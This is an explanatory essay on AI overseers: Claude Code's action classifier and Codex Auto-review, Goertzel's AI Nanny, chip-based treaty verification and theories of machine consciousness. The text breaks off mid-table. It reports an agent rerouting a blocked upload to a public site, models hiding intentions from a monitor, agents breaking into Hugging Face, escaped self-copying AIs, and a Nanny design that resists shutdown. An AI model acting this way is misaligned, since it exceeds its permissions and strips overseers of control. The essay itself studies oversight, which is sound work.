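# Can an AI without consciousness or goals monitor and restrain other AIs?

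## What monitoring, restraint, consciousness and goals mean here

An AI overseer is an AI system that people use to monitor other AI systems and help restrain them. Monitoring means observing what another AI does or writes and judging whether it is harmful or forbidden. Restraint means blocking, interrupting or shutting down another AI, or preventing anyone from building it. Simple overseers already run inside commercial products. Some researchers think the world will need much stronger ones to deal with rogue AI (an AI acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend) and unsanctioned development (building AI in breach of a law, a treaty or some other agreed limit). An overseer strong enough for that would itself be a capable AI that people would have to worry about, which is why there is interest in building one that has no experiences, no goals and little freedom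 to act.

### A blocked upload

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, writes files, runs commands and sends data over the network. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a task inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier, a second AI that reviews proposed actions before they run, blocked the step, and the software asked the user what to do next. Without the classifier, the software would have had to ask the user for approval every time. Users approve 97% of such prompts, which suggests that many of them click without reading.

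OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer where it may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. Each request goes to a separate reviewer agent, which sees a condensed transcript of the session and the exact action Codex proposes, but not Codex's private reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill gaps in the record, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, the software tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and to either find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

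*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative tally of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and get no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and denies 7. After those denials, Codex finds a safer route in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. The paper also explains that the agent should not review itself because OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the sandbox boundary as another obstacle.

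An overseer in this position must observe what the agent is about to do, judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, decide whether to allow the action, and enforce any refusal. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) similarly divides the work that people hand to machines into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree within a single system, from fully manual to fully automatic.

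In Codex, the AI reviewer's main role is to judge a command and decide whether to allow it, which it does in a single step under a policy that people wrote. Ordinary code gives the reviewer the transcript and blocks the command if the reviewer denies it. Code of this kind, which calls a model, passes it tools and acts on its outputs, is called a scaffold.

A designer could limit the AI to estimating risk. For example, the AI might estimate a 3% chance that publishing a report would expose private data, and a line of code would block any action with a risk above 1%. People would have made the decision in advance by choosing the 1% limit. A check that blocks an action or answer when its estimated risk of harm is too high is called a guardrail. LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation, wants to get the risk estimate from its Scientist AI, a system meant to explain data and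 estimate probabilities without having goals.

### Intelligence, experience, goals and room to act

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it involves goals. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines it as the "ability to accomplish goals". On that definition, intelligence without goals seems contradictory, unless someone else supplies the goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves goals out and defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of epistemic abilities, which means learning, memory, and reasoning from what one knows. The case for an overseer without goals needs this narrower sense. An overseer has to understand what a command will do to a database, but whether it prefers one outcome for the database over another is a separate question.

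Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. By the usual definition, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave in 1974, a system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system. Ned Block later distinguished it from access consciousness, in which a system has information available for reasoning, verbal report and guiding action. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) allows that present AI systems may already have some access consciousness, and treats it as a separate question whether they have subjective experience too. An overseer needs something like access consciousness, since it has to use what it observes and report on it, so the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness.

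In simple cases, a system can be intelligent without being conscious. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems, probably better than most people, but that few would consider conscious. The example is sound, but it concerns a narrow skill and will not persuade someone who thinks that understanding other minds requires experience. Experience may also be possible without intelligence. As the neuroscientist Anil Seth puts it in the University of Sussex's *Conscious machines?*, "You don't have to be smart to suffer."

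Everyday language blurs these distinctions. People say that a thermostat switches on the heating when it "finds" the room too cold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk can be a workable model of the thermostat even without any evidence that it has an inner life. The same caution applies to the word "goal".

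A system is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others and chooses behaviour that brings about the ones it favours. A chess engine favours winning over losing and selects its moves accordingly, with no evident experience of either. Formal accounts of goals differ, but Fornasiere and colleagues give a usable test, which is whether the system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal.

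Fornasiere and colleagues apply the test to a classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". Suppose its designers train it on log likelihood, a score that rises with the probability it gave to the correct label. The expected score is then highest when the classifier reports the true frequencies, so the training favours neither label. If the designers instead count every "harmful" case double, and a share *p* of some class of actions is harmful, the best-scoring report rises from *p* to 2*p*/(1+*p*). For a true share of 40%, the classifier would report about 57%. They count this kind of bias towards one label as a preference.

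A guard ought to err on the side of caution, but designers can achieve this without tilting its estimates. A rule that blocks whenever the tilted estimate exceeds one half blocks exactly those actions whose true probability of harm exceeds one third. Designers could instead leave the estimate untilted and block whenever it exceeds one third. That would block the same actions, and the preference for caution would be in a rule that people can read and change. This is a good reason to keep estimating harm separate from deciding what to block.

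Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale often measures weight very well but can only display the result. A chess-playing robot can do a little more because it can move the pieces. A language model connected to the internet has the widest range of the examples Fornasiere and colleagues give, since it can write to people, search databases and run programs.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a human approving each one. It is easily confused with affordances, but Codex's settings illustrate the difference. In the default mode, a person must approve each step beyond the sandbox, whereas with Auto-review an AI gives the approval. Switching to Auto-review doesn't give Codex new folders to write to or network access, or make the model smarter, but Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times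 less often. A third setting, Full Access, also widens affordances by removing the sandbox's limits.

An agent, in the strict sense, has a high degree of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. The definition does not include consciousness, so an overseer without experience could still be an agent, and a dangerous one. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three ingredients substantially reduces the risk. A highly intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The case without affordances does not fully apply to an overseer, because to oversee anything it must show its estimate to somebody or pass it to some code. Whatever people or code then do with the estimate is an effect on the world.

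### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The hope of getting an AI's power without its agency is older than LawZero. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted strong AIs into "castes", which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly pursuing long-range objectives. Bostrom added the tool, an idea that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had defended in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or leave. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data, but the agent then executes that action while the tool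 displays it. In the discussions Karnofsky was answering, an oracle was usually an agent that had goals and that people had locked in a box. He argued, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, that a tool would have no motive to trick anybody.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, the research group Karnofsky was criticising, had already argued that even a question-answering machine needs goals, because it must plan what to learn and pick an answer from an enormous number of possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't explain why ordinary software works well in tool mode, and the disagreement has never been fully resolved.

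*Superintelligence 15* separates goal-directedness from how much continuing say people have in what an AI does. This leaves room for what it calls an autonomous tool, such as an AI that reads scientific papers all day and writes readable books about them without trying to bring about any particular result. A goal-free overseer would often have to be a tool of this sort, because it would save no labour if a person had to approve each of its 720 reviews. The guide describes autonomous tools as plausible only for the limited range of tasks that need little direction beyond what a designer can supply in advance. It is not obvious that overseeing other AIs is such a task.

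### One's own AIs and other people's

Anthropic and OpenAI built their reviewers to oversee AIs that run inside their own products. People also use "oversight" to mean stopping AIs that somebody else runs or builds, which is a very different job. *The Singapore Consensus* treats the two separately, with developers monitoring their own systems and society monitoring the wider field.

Operators can have an overseer review an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. Each request reaches the overseer automatically, the command does not run until the overseer answers, and the overseer refuses by withholding approval. *The Singapore Consensus* describes the Scientist AI in this role, where it would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates a safety specification and reject actions that might be unsafe. The overseer still sees only the requests sent to it. Codex's reviewer never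 looks at actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could send a request that looks benign.

An AI run by a stranger doesn't send the monitor requests, so somebody has to find it first. The evidence is indirect: where AI chips have gone, legally or illegally, what jobs run on them, and which identifying marks a model carries. The judgement is also different, because whether a training run breaches a treaty is partly a legal question. A government or an international body would presumably decide, and acting on the decision would mean interfering with equipment whose owner may not consent. *The Singapore Consensus* discusses hardware mechanisms that could halt a job when it fails an authentication check and might help verify compliance across borders, but engineers have yet to make them practical.

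An AI becomes harder to restrain once it has copied itself to machines outside its operator's control, because it no longer needs anyone's permission to act and the operator's guardrail can no longer block its actions. The proposal to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail applies to AIs whose operators cooperate. The AI Nanny, an older proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, would hold back the development of more powerful AI everywhere. Good results at guarding a coding agent are therefore very little evidence that the Nanny would work.

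Is a capable AI overseer needed, or could people, laws and ordinary software do the work? If it is needed, can it understand what it is watching without phenomenal consciousness? Can it lack goals, including those that nobody specified but that training produced? How much freedom to act must it have, given that blocking a command and halting a foreign training run are so different? Would an overseer built within those limits be good enough against AIs that may be trying to evade it?

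## The argument that restraining AI development takes a capable AI

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that people and their governments will not be able to hold back dangerous technology by themselves, and that the job needs an AI somewhat more intelligent than they are. He was writing about the Singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow. He wanted a Singularity, but he wanted people to have time first to work out how to make it a good one. His argument has five premises, which come to this:

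1. Nobody can practicably halt the rapid advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more and more damage with less skill and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to keep watch on technology around the world and step in before a disaster.
4. A limited guardian AI is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
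5. A permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel concluded that trying to build such a guardian, which he called an AI Nanny, is probably a good idea. Of the five premises, the first four are predictions that he thought likely but not certain, and the fifth is a value judgement.

Goertzel arrived at the Nanny largely by finding fault with the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up selected dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce such fine distinctions. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, and Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity and continue. Yudkowsky hoped for Friendly AI, a superintelligence that would stay benevolent toward people however much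 it rewrote itself, but nobody knew how to make one.

The five premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. If technology keeps advancing, small groups become able to do terrible damage and people are unable to keep watch, then humanity is in trouble. But this doesn't show that an AI would do better, that nothing simpler would work, or that the guardian would be less dangerous than the things it guards against. The premise about difficulty adds little, because it compares the Nanny only with a reliably good superintelligence, which is about the hardest thing anyone has proposed to build. Nearly anything else would be easier, including a large inspectorate.

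The premise about keeping watch also conflates monitoring with restraint. People may be very bad at monitoring AIs but quite good at restraining them. For example, an inspector who had no idea what a computer was working on could still cut the power to the building.

### An agent by design

Goertzel imagined an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would also have an explicit list of goals and choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. That makes it an agent in the strict sense, though Goertzel doesn't list consciousness among its features.

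Several of the goals restrain the Nanny itself. It should strongly resist changing its own goals or quickly raising its intelligence. It should avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand, and it should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its instructions. Within 200 years it must hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Other goals, such as ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods, have little to do with guarding anything.

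The goal that would restrain AI development is to prevent technologies that threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. This wording is odd because it protects the Nanny's power to act, and protects people only as far as the other goals do. It would also ban a device that let people switch the Nanny off. AI safety researchers usually worry that an AI will resist shutdown as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In this design, resisting shutdown is close to an explicit goal, and only the Nanny's respect for majorities and openness to correction count against it. Goertzel called his sketch simplified and idealised, though, and a later draft could have fixed the wording.

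He chose 200 years for convenience. He suggested that if people still didn't know how to launch a good Singularity by then, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. His journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that permanent limits are undesirable.

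Goertzel saw two ways to install the Nanny. One party could impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw how serious the risks were. He recommended an open, international and democratic project to prevent the builders from adding a secret override for themselves. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. He found the idea of a Nanny odious himself, and compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary.

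### Is a safe Nanny any easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a Nanny would be comparatively easy to build. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, they suggested that its builders would probably have to solve the central problem of Friendly AI, which is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically modifies itself. If they are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny could also build most of a safe superintelligence, and would have much less reason to build the Nanny.

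In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel said that engineers could probably make an AI well above the human level without designing it for radical self-modification, and he complained that the objection came without reasons. Muehlhauser argued that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves, because being more capable helps with almost any goal. He took this from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AIs with very different goals would share certain basic drives. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's argument was evolutionary and might apply to a population of AIs competing for resources, but the Nanny would have no serious competitors.

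In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that even without competition, a superhuman AI would look for ways around any hard-wired rules that interfered with its final goals, because intelligent systems make plans to achieve their goals. He was discussing such rules in general, but the Nanny's inhibitions are an obvious example.

Muehlhauser is right that a planner can use more intelligence even when it has no rivals. His point about hard-wired rules is weaker against the Nanny, because Goertzel put the inhibitions among its goals. An AI that counts its own rapid improvement as a bad outcome has no reason to look for a way around the ban. But the ban is hard to write. It has to settle, for example, whether the AI may design a cleverer assistant or take over more computers to run on. Goertzel accepted that nobody can specify such goals perfectly, so he wanted the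 Nanny to be open-minded about having misread them. He also accepted that it might misread that instruction.

Goertzel's own view of intelligence raises another difficulty. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he doubted that explicit goals alone could drive a highly intelligent system in the real world. He expected such systems to drift away from stupid goals, and predicted that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something else. The Nanny is safe only if its goals stay roughly as written for as long as two centuries. Goertzel might reply that guarding humanity is not a stupid goal, but he gives no reason to think that the Nanny's goals would not drift too.

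The way people now build AI makes the objection stronger. Goertzel expected programmers to write goals explicitly into systems like OpenCog, his own project. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers didn't understand well how it worked, and gave a close copy of the human brain as an example. Today's most capable AIs are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and their developers understand them only in part. A developer who wanted a Nanny would have trouble giving it the right goals, well before any radical self-modification.

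Goertzel never got the detailed argument he had asked for, though Muehlhauser agreed that the Nanny deserved several papers of its own. The dispute is only about an overseer with goals, because one without goals has none to keep stable. Goertzel assumed that an AI doing this job would have goals, but his premises give no reason why it should.

### Police without a superintelligence

A less intelligent guardian would also avoid some of the problem. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* starts from what he regards as a contradiction. He argues that people must not create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with nearly any kind of problem, because nobody can prove it would be safe. Yet they seem to need powerful AI to stop others from creating AGI and to protect them from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. He considers several kinds of AI that would only half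 exist, including AI without agency and AI built out of human minds. The kind he develops has no general intelligence and gets its strength from enormous amounts of data and the organisation that runs it. Existing intelligence software works in a similar way, searching large databases for hidden connections between people.

A government could use this software to run what Turchin calls AI police, which would identify people and companies engaged in banned AI research. The authorities would install monitoring tools in every research centre able to do such work. Turchin compares the signs the software would detect to smoke from a fire. But people running a secret project would try not to produce those signs if they learned which ones the software detects.

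Software of this kind gives nobody authority over a foreign laboratory, so Turchin describes how a state might acquire it. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals, perhaps by locating their weapons. The state takes control of the world and sets up global surveillance. It then bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin says he is not recommending this, only working out what a hypothetical rational actor would do. He also thinks such an advantage might last no more than a year, which leaves little time to check that the advantage is real.

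Turchin acknowledges that a state could start a world war if it overestimated its lead, or become a global tyranny if it succeeded. Corrupt officials could also use the system for their own profit. He thinks the conqueror would more likely be motivated by nationalist or sectarian aims than by AI safety. The software in this plan may have no goals of its own, but it would serve those of a spy agency.

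Turchin's version separates the overseer's intelligence from its powers, which Goertzel had combined. Whether the overseer has cameras, access to laboratories and the power to intervene depends on what people allow it, or force others to allow it, rather than on how intelligent it is.

### Preventive policing and defensive AI

Bostrom gave the most careful general argument for this kind of policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials, and a few people out of billions would do it.

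Bostrom thinks a black ball would very probably be fatal under what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals before they act, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. So if technology keeps advancing, civilisation may survive only by leaving that condition. Where individuals are the threat, leaving it requires preventive policing good enough to catch practically everyone who tries to use the technology destructively.

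Bostrom illustrates how far this might go with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs sort the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who review it and decide what to do. He doesn't urge anyone to build this. In this design, machines have to do the first sorting because it would take too many people to watch everyone. People still decide on the restraint, and the machines need no goals beyond whatever sorting recordings requires.

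Advanced AI is still far from being a black ball of this sort, such as a bomb that people could make in their kitchens, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. It could come closer if somebody published or stole a dangerous model, or if better methods let people train one on ordinary computers. The case for watching everybody therefore depends on how far the technology has already spread.

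In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio supports strict regulation but expects that sooner or later somebody will get around it, or make a mistake, and release a rogue AI. He therefore wants countermeasures ready in advance, including AI systems that can defend against hostile ones. Such a mistake has become easier to imagine since OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

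A defence strong enough to defeat a powerful AI would also be useful to anyone who wanted to dominate other people, so Bengio wants publicly accountable, non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop it under multilateral oversight. If one laboratory failed, or a government captured it, the others could respond. Turchin's plan is nearly the opposite, since it depends entirely on one agency being secretly ahead. Under Bengio's plan, however, each additional laboratory is one more place from which somebody could steal the system.

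Bengio also gives the AI a different role than Goertzel does. Goertzel's Nanny would prevent dangerous development everywhere, whereas Bengio's defensive AI is for cases in which prevention has already failed. Bengio's claim is more modest and more plausible. It leaves open how much of the prevention people could manage without AI.

### Chips, data centres and inspectors

Goertzel's premise that nobody can halt technology treats technology as a single thing. It may not hold for the most advanced AI, which depends on chips that only a few dozen highly advanced factories can make. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) work out how governments could use this dependence to stop dangerous AI development around the world.

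Governments would start with the chips. Manufacturers and distributors would report where they had sent them, and owners would move them into a small number of registered data centres, where inspectors would count them. A treaty would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. The data centres would have switches for turning chips off and limits on the connections between chips. Accountants and inspectors would do most of this work.

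Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and grade how ready each is. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, twelve would take significant work, and eight don't yet have working prototypes. The table gives examples from both ends of the scale.

| Target | No technical obstacle | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that verify their own location |
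| Production of chips | Spotting new factories, verifiably closing old ones | Checking new chips for built-in controls |
| Use of chips | Limits on training, controls at the data centre | Controls inside chips, monitoring by software, controls on home computers |
| AI developers | Compulsory reports, outside testing, whistleblowers | Automated auditors |
| Spread of models | Restricting access and public release | Models that run only on particular hardware |
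| Research | Tracking key researchers | None listed |

The automated auditors in the right-hand column, which are AI systems that monitor AI development, are the only measure on the list that amounts to an AI overseer. Barnett and colleagues want them for privacy, a reason that doesn't appear among Goertzel's premises. A company that would never let a rival government's inspectors read its code might accept a machine that read everything and reported only violations. The low grade dates from 2025 and may now be too pessimistic about reading and judging, since OpenAI's reviewer already does a version of this for Codex, though auditing a laboratory that wants to deceive the auditor is harder.

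The simplest plan in the paper is a moratorium on producing new advanced AI chips, which requires no judgement about software. The factories are large, costly and fragile, and rival states could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had shut down. Barnett and colleagues think that this alone might delay dangerous AI by decades if it starts early enough. Timing matters because a moratorium wouldn't affect chips already made, and they cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

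Other work on checking treaties supports the same conclusion. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections need access to the site, and the remaining methods need special features in the chips. Apart from the chip-based methods, people have used most of these to check on other weapons and industries.

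Goertzel's argument that rival powers will never agree to stop is a serious objection to a moratorium, but it doesn't favour the Nanny. He admitted that installing a Nanny would take either a seizure of power or unusual cooperation among the strongest governments. Governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world's cameras and robots could surely agree to count computer chips. Inspection also makes agreement a little easier, because each side can stop when it sees that the other has stopped.

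### Where inspection runs out

Controls on chips work best against training, which needs large numbers of them in one place for a long time. They are weaker against inference, which means running an already trained model. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous models already exist, rules about training matter less and governments have to control how people use those models. A building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of AIs that do research for a forbidden project. Inspectors could turn everything off, but that would stop the permitted uses too. To allow some work and forbid the rest, something has to understand what the chips are doing, and they produce far too much for people to read.

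As researchers find ways to train capable models with less computing power, the models that can be trained under any fixed limit become more capable, and the controls might eventually have to cover home computers. Barnett and colleagues therefore include restrictions on research. Governments would ban certain lines of work, monitor AI researchers' computers and perhaps track where the leading researchers live and work. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this would greatly expand government power. The arrangement also begins to resemble Turchin's AI police, but with human officers. Restraining AI late therefore involves surveillance, whether or not an AI does the watching.

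The hardest case is a rogue AI that has already escaped. If it runs in a few known data centres, people can shut them down, which Barnett and colleagues consider technically fairly straightforward. If copies are running on thousands of personal computers, investigators first have to find them, perhaps through internet addresses or identifying marks in the text the AI produces. They warn that finding the copies could be effectively impossible. Some measures would slow the spread, such as making cloud companies, online banks and freelance job sites check that their customers are human. As a crude last resort, governments could cut off parts of the electricity grid, use electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, or release cyberweapons of their own, but it is unclear whether even these would work.

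Goertzel's premise about keeping watch is therefore true of some tasks and false of others. People with fairly simple devices can find large data centres, count chips and close factories. They can't monitor everything that millions of chips are doing or keep up with a program that copies itself in seconds. The case for an AI overseer is good for these jobs, although how strong the overseer must be compared with the AI it watches is a separate question. The case also gets better the longer governments put off the simple controls, because every dangerous model that somebody trains and releases in the meantime shifts work from tasks people can do to tasks they can't.

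The two jobs left for an AI make very different demands. The first is monitoring what the chips are doing, which an AI could do by reporting a probability to an inspector who can shut them off. The second is chasing escaped copies, which may not allow for an inspector. Analysts at the RAND Corporation have considered sending specialised AI tools after a rogue AI, and these tools would have to enter computers without their owners' consent.

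## Whether a capable overseer needs consciousness

An overseer has four tasks: observing, judging how much harm an action might cause, deciding and enforcing. Only judging calls for much intelligence, so if any of the four needs conscious experience, it is probably judging.

Judging requires at most access consciousness, which means having information that the system can reason with and report. A simple overseer may lack even that. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition from Block that also includes rational control of action, and an overseer that only displays a probability has hardly any action to control.

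A capable overseer might have experiences anyway. Some philosophers suspect that access and phenomenal consciousness always occur together, or even that they are the same property. If so, engineers who gave an overseer good enough access to its own information would also give it experiences, whether or not they wanted to.

Experiments suggest that people's performance on a task doesn't always depend on what they consciously experience. In a masking experiment, researchers flash an image and immediately follow it with another, so that viewers never see the first. The unseen image can still speed up their later responses. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two masking conditions in which people identified a shape equally well, although they reported seeing it more often in one than in the other. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* argues that even complex, goal-directed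 behaviour can occur without awareness. The experiments show that some skills don't need experience, but they leave open whether much more demanding ones do, such as working out that forty harmless-looking commands add up to a theft of data.

### What the main theories imply

According to global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and share a small workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and this makes it conscious. Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party, which involves looking in the fridge, remembering what the guests like, imagining the food and weighing the options. An overseer that detected an attack by piecing together scattered evidence would be doing something similar.

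On this theory, making an AI more capable could easily make it conscious. Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, was working at the time on AI with workspace-like features because he expected them to make it more capable. Designers could still avoid a workspace by making information flow in only one direction, so that none returns to the specialised parts, but it is unclear how much capability the AI would lose.

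Higher-order theories hold that consciousness depends on a system's awareness of its own states. In the version that Butlin and colleagues examine most closely, a monitoring mechanism labels some perceptions as reliable and others as noise, and passes the reliable ones to a system that forms beliefs and selects actions. An overseer would benefit from the monitoring mechanism because it should know how far to trust its reading of the evidence. Butlin and colleagues describe one way to build such a monitor, in which one network infers the hidden causes of the data and another estimates how probable those inferences are, much as a careful predictor should. Forming beliefs and selecting actions requires an agent, however, and designers could leave that part out.

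Integrated information theory, by contrast, identifies consciousness with the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system, so it depends on how the hardware is connected rather than how clever the program is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, reads the theory as implying that some current AI systems are slightly conscious and that engineers could easily design others with as much consciousness as they liked. Prestes, in *Pseudo Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, lists work by Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, among the accounts that reject or heavily restrict AI consciousness. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the same program could run on two machines with very different physical structures. A designer who took the theory seriously would therefore focus more on the choice of chips than on the software.

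The question is easiest to answer on biological views of consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes biological naturalism, which Anil Seth defends, as the claim that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate. If this is right, an overseer running on ordinary chips would have no experiences, however capable it became. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* suggests that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because they find both in themselves, which is weak evidence about anything built differently.

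Some writers in this tradition emphasize self-maintenance, the way living things keep repairing and regulating themselves. If a machine could meet that condition, one designed to keep itself running might be conscious, but capability alone wouldn't make it so. Such a machine would presumably also be motivated to survive, which is a bad trait in an overseer for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

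Under two of these four families of theory, greater capability could lead to consciousness, while the other two require something more. Nobody has shown which family is right. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers estimated a probability of about 25% that AI would be conscious within a decade.

### The indicator method

Butlin and colleagues propose a way to assess particular systems for consciousness without first choosing a theory of it. They assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They don't claim to know that this view is true, but they adopt it because it makes AI consciousness possible in principle and makes an AI's workings relevant evidence.

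"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" takes theories of consciousness that have experimental support and restates their conditions as fourteen indicators, which are properties an engineer could look for. An assessor checks for each indicator by examining how the system works and how its developers trained it. Sometimes the design doesn't show whether an indicator is present, because a network can acquire a property during training that nobody designed. The assessor then has to look at what the network's internal layers encode.

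The last step is to estimate how likely the system is to be conscious, which depends on how closely it matches a theory, how well supported the theory is, and how likely functionalism is to be true. Suppose someone gives functionalism a 50% chance, gives global workspace theory a 40% chance if functionalism is true, and finds that a system has a complete workspace. This alone would justify about 20% confidence that the system is conscious. Removing the workspace would remove that 20%, but it would not affect the chance that functionalism is false and the system is conscious because of something like its physical wiring.

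Butlin and colleagues look at how systems work because behaviour is easy to imitate. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* reports that dozens of ChatGPT users contacted its author early in 2025 because the chatbot was claiming to be "waking up". A model that has learned from human writing can produce such claims whether or not it experiences anything. Chalmers considered four pieces of evidence for consciousness in language models: their reports of it, the impression they make on users, their conversational ability and their degree of general intelligence. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), he found none of them strong.

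In 2023 Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that engineers could probably build most or all of the indicators of consciousness with existing techniques. The systems they examined included language models of the GPT-4 generation, a virtual rodent, and a DeepMind agent that learned new tasks in a simulated world. The first conclusion is less secure now, because today's AI agents work for hours, keep notes and pursue tasks through trial and error, so an assessor would find more of the indicators. The second conclusion is, if anything, more plausible than it was in 2023.

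More data about people won't fix one weakness in the method. Jonathan Birch, a co-author, had pointed out in work on animals that human evidence can show that a process is enough for consciousness in humans, but not how much the process can change before consciousness disappears. A strict reading of a theory might exclude everything but brains, while a loose one might include very simple programs. The original list also omits integrated information theory because that theory conflicts with functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* extends the method to such theories and to those that tie consciousness to living organisms, but does not establish how much weight each theory deserves.

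### A predictor that answers once and forgets

The simplest overseer that might be useful is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It receives a description of a proposed action, passes it through its layers once, returns the probability of harm, and keeps no memory of the question. Its developers trained it to predict accurately and never rewarded it for what happened afterwards. The fourteen indicators apply to it roughly as follows.

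| Theory | Indicator | In this predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Input systems that process information repeatedly | No |
| | Organised representations of a scene | Not from text alone |
| Global workspace | Specialised modules working in parallel | Weak case |
| | A shared workspace with limited capacity | Weak case |
| | Broadcast from the workspace to every module | No |
| | Calling on modules one after another | No |
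| Higher-order | Perception that is noisy or partly generated from within | Probably not |
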